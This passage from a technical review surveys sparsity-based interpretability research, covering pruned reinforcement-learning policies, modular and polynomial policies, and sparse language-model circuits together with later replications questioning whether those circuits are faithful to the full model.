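Tan and colleagues went further on the simulated robots, looking for the highest sparsity at which an agent stayed within about 3% of the dense agent's score. With one common training algorithm, the actors lost 98% of their weights for Hopper, 97% for Walker2D, 96% for Ant and 90% for HalfCheetah. If the dense actors had two hidden layers of 256 units, a common choice, that would leave about 1,400, 2,100, 3,800 and 7,100 weights respectively.

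Pruning can improve an agent. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) tests Zhu and Gupta's gradual pruning schedule on Atari agents. In a large Q-network with image layers widened threefold, removing 90% or 95% of the weights raised the score by 33%, and removing 99% left it about the same. The same kind of agent gained little from pruning when it used a smaller, older network design.

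Removing 99% of the weights is less extreme than it sounds because the network was first made three times as wide. Tripling the width multiplies the number of weights between two image layers by nine, and the number between the last image layer and the next layer by three. The pruned network therefore has roughly 3% to 9% as many weights as the original dense network, which is on the order of 100,000 weights by a rough count from the architecture.

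### Lottery tickets and the choice of inputs

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a dense network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task alone. Researchers usually find this "winning ticket" by repeated magnitude pruning, resetting the surviving weights to their starting values before each new round of training. In reinforcement learning, Tan and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues (2020) reached about 99% sparsity without loss of performance, and that Vischer and colleagues (2022) reached about 95%.

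According to Graesser and colleagues, Vischer and colleagues found that a winning ticket's success depends heavily on keeping the right input features, and not on any general quality of the starting weights. If so, this would help interpretability, because a list of the inputs a policy uses is easy to read even when its hidden layers are not.

But some pruning methods make it hard to see which inputs a policy uses. Graesser and colleagues got better results by keeping a larger fraction of the weights in small layers, with each layer's share of the remaining weights proportional to its inputs plus its outputs. For a Hopper actor at 90% sparsity, this keeps about two-thirds of the weights in the first layer, 5% in the middle layer and all of them in the last. Each input then keeps about 170 of its 256 connections on average, so the policy can still use every input.

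In the offline experiments of Arnob and colleagues, the program could move weights between layers. The first layer started out sparser and became denser during training because its weights received higher importance scores. This also suggests that input connections are valuable, but it doesn't show which inputs the policy could do without.

### How small a working policy can be

Much smaller policies exist for some of these tasks. Kohler and colleagues' MountainCar policy has nine parameters. Graesser and colleagues trained Q-networks with about 265,000 weights on the same task, so even their highest sparsity, 99%, would leave about 2,600 weights.

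CartPole has an even simpler solution. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. A linear rule with one weight per observation is enough to keep the pole up. It pushes the cart right if the weighted sum is positive and left otherwise.

In *Optimal Policy Sparsification and Low Rank Decomposition for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Goddla (2024) trained policies for CartPole and LunarLander (a simulated spacecraft landing) with a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. The table gives the result for the sparsest policy that Goddla selected for each task.

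| Task | Parameters before | Share set to zero | Parameters left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 11,042 | 28% | 7,900 | 500 (the maximum) |
| LunarLander | 11,620 | 53% | 5,500 | 206 |

The paper describes a single hidden layer of 128 units, which would give only 898 parameters for CartPole. But its reported parameter totals exactly match a network with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units.

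A network of that shape could still play CartPole with nine nonzero parameters. One unit in the first hidden layer uses four weights to compute a weighted sum of the four observations, and adds a bias large enough to keep the result positive. One weight in each of the three later layers carries the result to the score for pushing right, and a second bias, on the score for pushing left, cancels the offset.

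Goddla approximated the weight matrices of one dense CartPole policy by products of much smaller matrices, which reduced its size by 79%, to about 2,300 numbers, without losing any reward. This method used no sparsity penalty, yet it left less than a third as many numbers as the penalty did.

The training procedure may explain part of the shortfall. Goddla set a target reward for each task and stopped training once the policy reached it, which may have left the penalty too little time to remove weights. Goddla then chose among ten penalty strengths by adding the reward to the percentage of zeros, so one point of reward counted as much as one percentage point of sparsity.

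Linear policies are also a useful baseline for the simulated robots. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained them by random search and got results competitive with the neural methods of the time. A linear policy needs 33 weights for Hopper, which has 11 observations and three joints, and 102 for HalfCheetah. Neural policies have since scored much higher on some robots, including HalfCheetah, so a linear policy doesn't always replace a larger one. Still, the linear Hopper policy has about a fortieth of the estimated 1,400 weights in the sparse Hopper actor of Tan and colleagues. The failure of the 700-weight HalfCheetah policy in the offline experiments must be partly due to the training method or the data, since a policy with 102 weights can make the robot run.

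For Atari games, Norton cites Cuccu and colleagues (2019), who evolved networks of 6 to 18 neurons that played competitively. A separate program first turned each screen into a short code, so the neuron count excludes most of the visual processing. Gaier and Ha (2019) evolved networks that could solve tasks through their pattern of connections alone, even when every connection had the same random weight.

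These comparisons suggest that the number of weights left after pruning depends more on the method than on the task. The experiment with fixed patterns on Ant indicates that training on reward may need connections that the finished policy does not. An L1 penalty may therefore remove more weights from a student that imitates a competent teacher than from a policy trained on reward. Toyer and colleagues obtained their two small policies by this kind of imitation.

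## Penalties combined with structure: modules and formulas

A policy with few weights can still be hard to read if its connections link units all over the network and the units compute nothing a person would recognise. Some researchers give each unit a position in space and penalise long connections more than short ones, so that the network splits into visible modules. Others replace the network with a sum of familiar terms, such as products and powers of the inputs, and train most of the coefficients to zero.

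### Penalising long connections

Swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes neither a network's output nor its L1 penalty, so nothing in ordinary training favours placing units that work together side by side. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduces a method that does favour this, called Brain-Inspired Modular Training. The idea comes from nerve fibres, which use more energy and space the longer they are.

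The method stacks the layers one above another and spreads the units of each layer evenly between positions 0 and 1. A connection between units at positions x and x′ has length

d = A|x − x′| + h

where h is the gap between layers and A sets how much sideways distance matters. The penalty is λ times the sum of d|w| over all the weights, with each bias counted as a connection of length h. If A is zero, all the lengths are equal and the penalty is plain L1.

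Each weight now has its own threshold, λd, for staying at zero. In the experiments on mathematical formulas, A was 2 and h was 0.1, so a vertical connection had length 0.1 and one running from edge to edge had length 2.1. To stay nonzero, the long connection had to lower the task loss 21 times as much per unit of weight as the vertical one.

Gradient descent alone often gets stuck with long connections that the network needs. Every 200 training steps, the program therefore tries to rearrange the units:

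1. It adds up the absolute weights into and out of each unit and picks the units with the largest totals in each layer.
2. For each of these, it calculates how the penalty would change if the unit swapped places with any other unit in the layer.
3. It makes the swap that lowers the penalty most, if any does.

Suppose a unit at position 0.9 is connected with a weight of 1 to a unit at 0.1. The connection has length 2 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7, so it adds 1.7λ to the penalty. Moving the first unit to 0.1 reduces this to 0.1λ. The unit it displaces may end up with longer connections, so the program compares totals. The network's output stays the same.

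In one test, a network learned two formulas at once, one using only the second and fourth inputs and the other only the first and third. It split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. On another pair of formulas, plain L1 gave a fairly sparse network without visible modules and a higher test loss than the full method.

Visible modules don't always perform separate functions, though. A network that learned to add numbers modulo 59 (like a clock with 59 hours) developed three branches. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the branches vote on the answer. The layout also depends on chance, since adding random noise of about 0.000001 to the starting weights was enough to produce a quite different network. All the tasks were small, and none involved a policy.

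### Horizontal and vertical modules

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle applied the method to reinforcement learning in *Induced Modularity*, using agents that play a game on a 4 × 4 grid. With the distance-weighted penalty, the policy separated into one module for horizontal moves and one for vertical moves. 85% of the parameters could be removed, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty also lowered the agents' return by 13.7% to 20.6%.

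The distance weighting did not make the networks sparser. Networks trained with plain L1 could lose up to 90% of their parameters, but drawings of them showed no comparable separation into modules.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) is a fuller follow-up study of three games, using hidden layers of 32 units instead of 64. The agent sees the positions of objects relative to itself, and its return is the share of games it wins. The table gives results at the penalty strength where modules first appeared.

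| Game | Reduction in parameters | Fall in return |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid with three moving obstacles | 90.5% | 11.4% |
| 3 × 3 × 2 grid with moving obstacles | 96.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 × 4 grid with two keys, only one of them correct | 89% | 0.8% |

With eight inputs and four actions, the full policy for the first game has 1,476 parameters, so about 140 remain.

The follow-up study changed the penalty on each weight to

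log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

Distances in this layout run from 1 to about 1.41. Subtracting 0.95 leaves 0.05 to 0.46, so for small weights the penalty on the longest connections is about nine times that on the shortest. The logarithm favours a few large weights over many small ones. Ignoring distance, the total penalty is 1.39 for two weights of 1 and 1.10 for a single weight of 2, whereas L1 would give 2 in both cases.

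The penalty coefficient stayed at zero for the first 20% of training and reached its full value at 30%. Soligo and colleagues chose this ramp after comparing several, because it balanced return and modularity well. They then deleted every weight smaller than 1% of the largest in its layer and trained the remaining weights without the penalty, which improved the return.

### Finding the modules automatically

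A person can pick out modules by eye in a drawing of 140 connections but not in one of 140,000. Soligo and colleagues therefore adapted the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding groups of units that have more connections with one another than chance would predict. Units in a layered network connect only to neighbouring layers, so the standard algorithm tends to split a module into pieces, which the adapted version merges back together.

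It chooses merges that raise the sum of two scores. The first is isolation, the share of a module's total connection weight that stays inside the module. The second measures how well the modules match groups of units whose activations rise and fall together. Averaged over the three games, isolation rose from 0.78 at the weakest penalty reported to 0.95 at the strongest.

The adapted algorithm was bound to score well because it optimises the same measures that Soligo and colleagues use to judge it. The standard algorithm gives better evidence that the penalty separates the network, because it doesn't optimise those measures and its modules still became more isolated as the penalty grew, from 0.53 to 0.80.

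Neither algorithm uses the units' positions on the map, so comparing the results with those from simpler penalties is also informative. Removing the distance weighting or the swaps lowered isolation, but by less as the penalty got stronger. Soligo and colleagues think a very sparse network splits into separate paths anyway. If so, plain L1 may produce some of the same modules without arranging them where a person can see them.

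### Testing a module by editing its weights

To find out what each module does, Soligo and colleagues changed its weights in a trained policy and watched 10,000 games. They either replaced every parameter in the module with −50, which was meant to disable it, or reversed the sign of every parameter. These are the results for a strongly penalised policy in the key game:

| Edit | Moves up or down | Moves left or right | Return |
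|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 0.94 |
| Vertical module set to −50 | 2% | 98% | 0.35 |
| Horizontal module set to −50 | 97% | 3% | 0.39 |
| Vertical module reversed | 99% | 1% | 0.14 |
| Horizontal module reversed | 1% | 99% | 0.08 |

The −50 edits are weaker evidence than they look. Large negative weights and biases leading to the scores for "up" and "down" will probably make those scores very low, whatever the module computed before. The edits therefore confirm only which actions the module feeds into, and the drawing already showed that.

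Reversing the signs is more informative. The agent moved almost entirely along the edited axis but rarely reached the key, as expected if the module chooses the direction along that axis. About 1% of these moves ended the game in failure and nearly all the others did not end it, which suggests that the agent wandered until the 100-step limit.

A policy trained with a weaker penalty won 99% of its games, but its modules were less separate. Disabling its vertical module cut vertical moves from 50% to 5%, but disabling its horizontal module cut horizontal moves only from 50% to 28%. Soligo and colleagues call their tests preliminary and suggest that editing activations might work better than editing weights.

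### What the separation costs

In the obstacle games, a stronger penalty made the policies rely more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles. When Soligo and colleagues raised the penalty further, the policies used only the goal's position.

The separation into axes probably contributes to this. An obstacle one column to the right is dangerous only if it is also in the agent's row or about to enter it. A module for horizontal moves therefore needs the obstacle's vertical position too, and two fully separate modules can't combine the coordinates. The key game depends less on combining coordinates. Both of its modules need an input that identifies the correct key, and both kept that input at every penalty strength. This would explain why the return fell by more than 11% in the obstacle games but by less than 1% in the key game.

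The obstacle policies became easier to describe partly because they stopped using the obstacle inputs, which were useful. This is easy to see in the drawing, where those inputs have no connections left.

Soligo and colleagues found a different kind of flaw in policies trained to play Pong. The six inputs are the heights of the two paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. A policy trained with the penalty had only 37 parameters, compared with 435 without it, and won every game. The drawings showed a strong connection from the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows the ball, so its position is a good clue to where the ball is, but the clue would fail against an opponent that played differently. Delfosse and colleagues had reported the same flaw in 2024. When Soligo and colleagues retrained without that input, policies could still win every game.

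The Pong policy formed only one module, since the paddle moves along a single axis. The flaw was visible because few connections remained, and plain L1 might have revealed it too.

### From weights to terms

Even a small module can do obscure arithmetic. In one of the networks of Liu and colleagues, part of the task was to compute x², and the surviving weights computed

−1.33x + 1.84 s(1.53x)

where s(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is the fixed function in each unit. For small z, s(z) is close to z/2 + z²/4. The term −1.33x cancels most of the linear part, leaving roughly 1.08x². The approximation gives 0.98 at x = 1 and 0.83 at x = −1. Few people would recognise a square in those three constants. If x² were one of the network's building blocks, a single coefficient of 1 would be enough.

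*Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024) builds policies from such blocks. The method lists a constant and every product of up to three inputs, including repeats such as m² and m³. Each action is a weighted sum of these terms, passed through tanh to keep it between −1 and 1. Only the actor changes, while the critic is still an ordinary dense network. Training uses reward, with no teacher to imitate. A related method, SINDy-RL, first trains a dense policy and then fits a sparse formula to it, which can add further error.

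### A penalty on the expected number of terms

Botteghi and Fasel remove terms with a gated L0 penalty, which they credit to Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2018). The aim is to penalise the number of nonzero coefficients directly, despite its lack of a slope. Botteghi and Fasel (2024), in *Sparsifying Parametric Models with L0 Regularization*, explain the construction in a tutorial:

1. Multiply each coefficient by a gate that is either 0 or 1. The number of open gates is then the number of terms in the formula.
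2. Make each gate random, with its own probability of being open. The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, which changes smoothly.
3. Replace the coin toss with a smooth calculation, because the task loss still has no slope if gates jump between 0 and 1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, compute (log(u/(1 − u)) + a)/β, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped sigmoid function. Training adjusts a separately for each gate, while β is fixed.
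4. Stretch the range so that it starts slightly below 0 and ends slightly above 1, then cut off whatever lies outside 0 to 1. The gate can now be exactly 0, exactly 1 or something in between.
5. Add to the loss λ times the sum, over all gates, of the probability that the gate is not 0.
6. After training, use a and no random number to set each gate permanently, and multiply the coefficients by the results.

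For example, with β = 2/3 and a stretched range from −0.1 to 1.1, a gate with a = 0 is nonzero 83% of the time. If training lowers a to −3, the gate is nonzero only 20% of the time, and its permanent value is exactly 0, so the term disappears.

The penalty depends on *a* but not on the size of the coefficient, so a coefficient of 7 is penalised no more than one of 0.1. This avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes, but the random gates add noise during training.

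### Formulas for a pendulum and for unstable waves

The tutorial tests the method on a pendulum that the agent must balance upright. The agent observes three numbers, which give 20 candidate terms of up to degree three. The polynomial policy did about as well as a dense network and learned slightly faster. A policy that combined powers with sines and cosines also did about as well, but one with only sines and cosines did worse.

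Botteghi and Fasel explain that sines and cosines alone are unsuitable for holding a system at a single point. The pendulum's speed may add to the difficulty, since it can reach 8 radians per second in this task. The sine of the speed changes sign at about 3.14, so a term meant to slow the pendulum would speed it up above that point. The tutorial contains no equations for the trained policies, so their length is unknown.

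The main paper does print equations. Its harder task is to calm the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves such as those in a flame front. Eight sensors measure the wave at evenly spaced points and eight actuators push on it. The policy also receives μ, a number between −0.25 and 0.25 that varies a force built into the equation. These nine inputs give 220 candidate terms for each actuator, or 1,760 in total. Botteghi and Fasel give the formulas for two actuators, where m1 to m8 are the sensor readings:

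- actuator 4: tanh(−7.524 m4 + 0.226 m3² − 2.128 m3 m7 − 2.659 m8 μ − 0.691 m1 μ² − 0.317 μ³)
- actuator 8: tanh(0.234 + 1.101 m5 − 1.853 m7 − 2.659 m8 − 6.481 m8³ − 2.993 m8 μ² − 0.567 μ³)

The formulas have six and seven terms. If the other six actuators are similar, about 50 of the 1,760 coefficients remain. (The number −2.659 appears in both formulas on different terms, which may be a copying error.)

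The largest coefficient for actuator 4 is on its own sensor. If m4 is 0.1 and the other inputs are zero, the action is tanh(−0.752) = −0.64, a strong push against the wave at that point. The last term hardly matters, because |μ³| never exceeds 0.016 and the term never exceeds 0.005. Even a count of six therefore slightly overstates how complicated the rule is.

Because of the constant in the second formula, this policy cannot hold the wave exactly flat. When μ is zero and the wave is perfectly flat, which is the target, actuator 8 still pushes with tanh(0.234) = 0.23, and the neighbouring actuators are too far away to cancel the push at that point. A reader can spot this flaw from the formula, but to find out whether a dense network has it too, someone would have to think of testing the network on these inputs.

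Botteghi and Fasel report returns as curves averaged over four runs. The gated policy earned the highest reward, in training and on new values of μ. In their example runs, it did better than an L1 version when μ was within the training range and about as well outside it. Outside the range, both sparse versions did much better than dense networks.

The ranking was the same on a second equation, which describes a substance that drifts, spreads and reacts. That task has 11 inputs and therefore 364 candidate terms per actuator. The paper prints no formulas for this task.

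### A newer comparison

*HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) uses the sparse polynomial policy as a baseline for newer methods. Limiting terms to products of at most two inputs leaves 55 candidate terms per action for the wave equation and 21 for a second task, steering a particle through a swirling current. The table gives average training rewards, where values closer to zero are better.

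| Method | Wave equation | Particle in a current |
|---|---|---|
| HypeRL | −70.4 | −34.2 |
| HypEMBER | −82.9 | −28.6 |
| SUNRISE | −143.0 | −49.3 |
| Sparse polynomial | −186.4 | −69.0 |
| Dense network | −207.9 | −76.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the polynomial and the dense network, because both were trained with TD3. On the wave equation, the gap between them is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 67 and 48). The gap is clearer on the particle task, where the standard deviations were 2.2 and 5.5.

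HypeRL and HypEMBER use one network to generate the weights of another, and SUNRISE and HypEMBER average several policies. All three did much better than the polynomial, but their policies are far harder to read.

On the wave equation, the polynomial policy's reward changed little when Botteghi and colleagues gave it wrong values of μ. They looked at the coefficients and found that those involving μ were close to zero. The policy tolerated errors in μ because it barely used μ, which may also partly explain its modest reward.

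### Calculating an action or describing a part

A person can calculate the next action from a short formula, but not from a list of modules. Someone who knows that one module of a policy handles vertical moves would still have to work through its weights to find out whether the agent will go up or down from a particular square. With a formula, anyone can calculate the push from actuator 4, but predicting how the wave responds to all eight actuators still takes a computer.

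Formulas also depend on a good choice of terms, as the pendulum policy made only of sines and cosines shows. The number of candidates grows quickly too. With n inputs and products of up to three, there are (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 terms for each action:

| Inputs | Candidate terms per action |
|---|---|
| 9 | 220 |
| 100 | 176,851 |
| 7,056 (an 84 × 84 image) | about 59 billion |

Botteghi and Fasel suggest first compressing the inputs with an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise its input in a few numbers. The resulting formula might be short, but to understand it a reader would need to know what each compressed number means, and another neural network would produce those numbers.

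Modules don't require a list of terms, and the network can compute any function it could before. But the labels "horizontal" and "vertical" depend on readable inputs and outputs. Soligo and colleagues gave their agents coordinates instead of images, and each action had an obvious direction. They have not tested the method on policies that work from images, where a module might have no such simple description.

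## Language models trained with few weights: smaller circuits and disputes over them

Language models provide the largest test of whether sparse weights make a network readable. A language model resembles a policy with thousands of possible actions, because it reads the text so far and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Gao and colleagues trained such models on Python code with as few as 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero. Their program fixes the number of nonzero weights directly instead of using an L1 penalty, so the results are evidence about sparse weights in general. An L1 penalty might have done better or worse.

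### Finding the part that does a task

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or channels, for each token in the text. Its layers read from the channels and add their results back. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain hidden units, usually called neurons, that process one token at a time. Attention layers move information between tokens. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token up to that point. It outputs an average of the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query.

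Most experiments used a model with eight layers and 2,048 channels. One part of the model is a dense table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which reflects how often one follows the other. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues added the table because each entry has a simple meaning and the sparse weights would otherwise have to store the same information.

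They wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it has to choose between two ways of adding to a variable, depending on whether the variable started as a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for a circuit, meaning the part of the network that carries out one behaviour. Its nodes are neurons, attention channels and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes. The search has four steps:

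1. Attach an on-off switch to every node.
2. Hold each switched-off node at its average activation over the training data, so that it carries no information about the current text.
3. Leave the weights alone and train the switches to lower the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes still on.
4. Adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

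On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. When Gao and colleagues froze the nodes of a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits contain something necessary for the tasks.

### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

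1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, a head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value. Its query is always positive. The head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the current token.
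3. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

This is close to what a programmer would write, and each node has a plain description. Only some nodes kept exactly one meaning across all the training data.

The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough that someone could find the circuit by following its edges, without choosing a task first. That would help an inspector who doesn't know which behaviours to look for.

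### A bracket counter and how to fool it

Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues found a flaw in the circuit for this task by reading it.

One attention channel detects open brackets. A head averages this signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a channel that stands for nesting depth. A second head makes two closing brackets more likely if the depth is above a threshold.

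A made-up example shows the weakness. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15 and one otherwise. A flat list of 10 tokens with one open bracket averages 0.10, and a nested list of the same length with two averages 0.20, so the model closes both correctly. But if a comment with a stray open bracket comes before the flat list, there might be two open brackets in 12 tokens. The average is then 0.17, and the model wrongly writes two closing brackets. The model also fails on a nested list of 40 tokens with two open brackets, because the average is only 0.05 and it writes one closing bracket instead of two.

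Both failures occurred in the full model as well as the extracted circuit, and errors on long lists tracked the activation of the depth channel. These results are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the researchers derived the failures from the mechanism before testing for them. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Those models may use the same method, but many other methods would also get worse on long lists.

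The drawing of this circuit, which has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, is incomplete. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the attention channels and neurons omitted from the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues removed some of these parts by hand because they seemed redundant, then scaled up others to compensate. In one case, they tested the redundancy by replacing a signal with a multiple of an earlier one. This raised the loss about 18% as much as deleting the signal did, so the signal was mostly but not entirely redundant.

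They also traced a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, but could only partly explain it. These three tasks looked the simplest, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

### What sparsity costs

For a fixed total number of weights, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made circuits smaller and predictions better, because a wider model has more places for its connections and fewer connections per neuron. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

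Wider sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and on one common chip the circuits that do this are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones. Zeros scattered through a matrix break up these blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, and conclude that no one will train a leading model this way. They had also not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

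Fewer weights did not improve every measure of readability. A full explanation of a neuron has to account for how strongly it is active as well as when. To test how much the strength matters, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. Many circuits still worked, but models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, even though they were harder to read as measured by circuit size.

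OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the approach "a very ambitious bet" and acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models remain uninterpreted. Twenty circuits for chosen tasks explain a small part of what even a small model of Python code can do.

### Does the circuit work the way the model does?

A circuit that gives the right answers may still get them in a different way from the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, a strict test with two requirements. If an explanation treats two activations of a node as equivalent, swapping them must not change the result. If it treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any other text must not change the result either. The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks.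 Holding unused nodes at their average activation is an easier version of the second requirement, and early attempts at the full version went much worse.

In February 2026, an independent replication gave more specific reasons for doubt. It trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three language tasks. As in the original work, sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though on one task the advantage was smaller and only some of the sparse models had it. The circuits also looked interpretable, but further tests found three problems.

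The first test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The extraction program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The larger size of the nonsense circuit is somewhat reassuring, but a reader who saw only that circuit could wrongly conclude that the model had learned the nonsense rule.

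Some nodes also changed roles. One node distinguished questions from statements in the extracted circuit but not in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head could no longer pick out the name in a sentence and gave every token equal weight. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.

The third problem was that the extracted circuits could fail on new cases. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. The examples used for extraction always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. The author repeated the extraction 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model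 got 81% of those cases right, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

A reply to the replication suggested how this can happen. Suppose four nodes add 3, −3, 2 and −2 to the score of some answer. These contributions cancel, so the full model never gives that answer. A search that can delete any node could keep only the two positive ones, leaving a circuit that always gives it. The reply proposed deleting random subsets of the unused nodes, or subsets chosen to make the circuit fail, so that a circuit can't depend on one particular combination of deletions.

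Normalisation can also help a bad circuit, because the final normalisation layer scales up the weak signal left after most nodes are deleted. When the replication held this scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Circuits from the larger model then performed better on same-gender sentences, but those from a smaller model performed worse.

The replication deleted nodes more harshly than the original method, setting them to zero instead of to their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Its author later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The author blames the extraction method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful. The obvious next step is to repeat the comparison between sparse and dense models with a better extraction method,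 since the present evidence doesn't show how much of the 16-fold difference would remain.

The bracket circuit is less open to this objection because the failures it predicted occurred in the full model.

Whether two models appear to share a circuit also depends on how the circuits are extracted and compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logic proofs. They compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights at zero. The two circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than random selections would, but the overlap was high among the ten highest-scoring attention heads. However, many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties the same way in both models. Breaking ties at random sharply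 reduced the overlap.

Some of their findings were better supported. Circuits for proofs that combined several rules contained nodes that the single-rule circuits lacked. Deleting these extra nodes from a sparse model reduced its accuracy on combined proofs but preserved most of its accuracy on single-rule proofs. This supports the claim that the nodes help to combine rules, even if the circuit is incomplete. At 75% sparsity, though, the models still have roughly 100 million weights, so they are much harder to read than those of Gao and colleagues.

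### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid the extraction problem by deleting only one weight from the full model. Another language model then proposes rules for when that weight matters, and the scoring method guards against vague rules.

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. The program first restores the weight only where the rule applies. If the loss is then 0.002 above normal, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. Next, the program restores the weight only where the rule does not apply. If the loss is then 0.009 above normal, the other places recover 10%. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, the other places recover at most 25%, and the rule applies to at most half of the text.

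The next table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. All the sampled weights came from MLP layers. To count in the last column, a weight had to pass reliably across ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One fresh sample | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
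| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse model does less than twice as well as the dense one on the text used to write the rules, but more than six times as well under the strict test. The program picks the best of 100 candidate rules for each weight, so some rules fit the text they were written from by luck, including most of those that passed for the dense models.

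The weights with the largest effect on the loss are also the easiest to interpret. Among nonzero weights with a large effect, 20% to 30% were interpretable in the sparse models, compared with 0% to 3% in the dense ones. The dense figure rests on few cases because dense models spread their computation over many weights, so hardly any single weight has a large effect. Testing one weight at a time therefore puts dense models at a disadvantage. Even so, among weights with effects of similar size, a larger share were interpretable in the sparse models.

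One example from the story model is a weight that matters mainly around verbs of speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

### Sparse explanations of dense models

Since leading models will stay dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a bridge at every layer that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards nearly the same predictions when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

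In one test, the researchers found the sparse channel that represents the type of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. They used the bridge to translate this change and applied it to the dense model, which then gave a much higher probability to a single closing mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the bridge finds directions that influence the dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model carries out the same steps as the sparse circuit. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, to limit the compute needed.

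Another approach uses less compute and needs no second model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The product only approximates W, so they fit A and B to give nearly the same outputs as W on a small sample of real activations.

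When the replacements were equally accurate, this method needed fewer connections per circuit than the main alternatives and less than 1% of their training data. It worked on a model with 27 billion parameters, but Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in that model. In GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model from 2019, they replaced every attention and MLP matrix and had to retrain the nonzero values because the errors of the 48 replacements add up. The circuits come from a search for important units that holds the unused ones at their average values, so the doubts about faithfulness apply here too.

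### Are dense neurons readable already?

The case for sparsity, despite its large drawbacks, rests partly on the belief that neurons in dense models mix too many concepts to be interpretable. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts.

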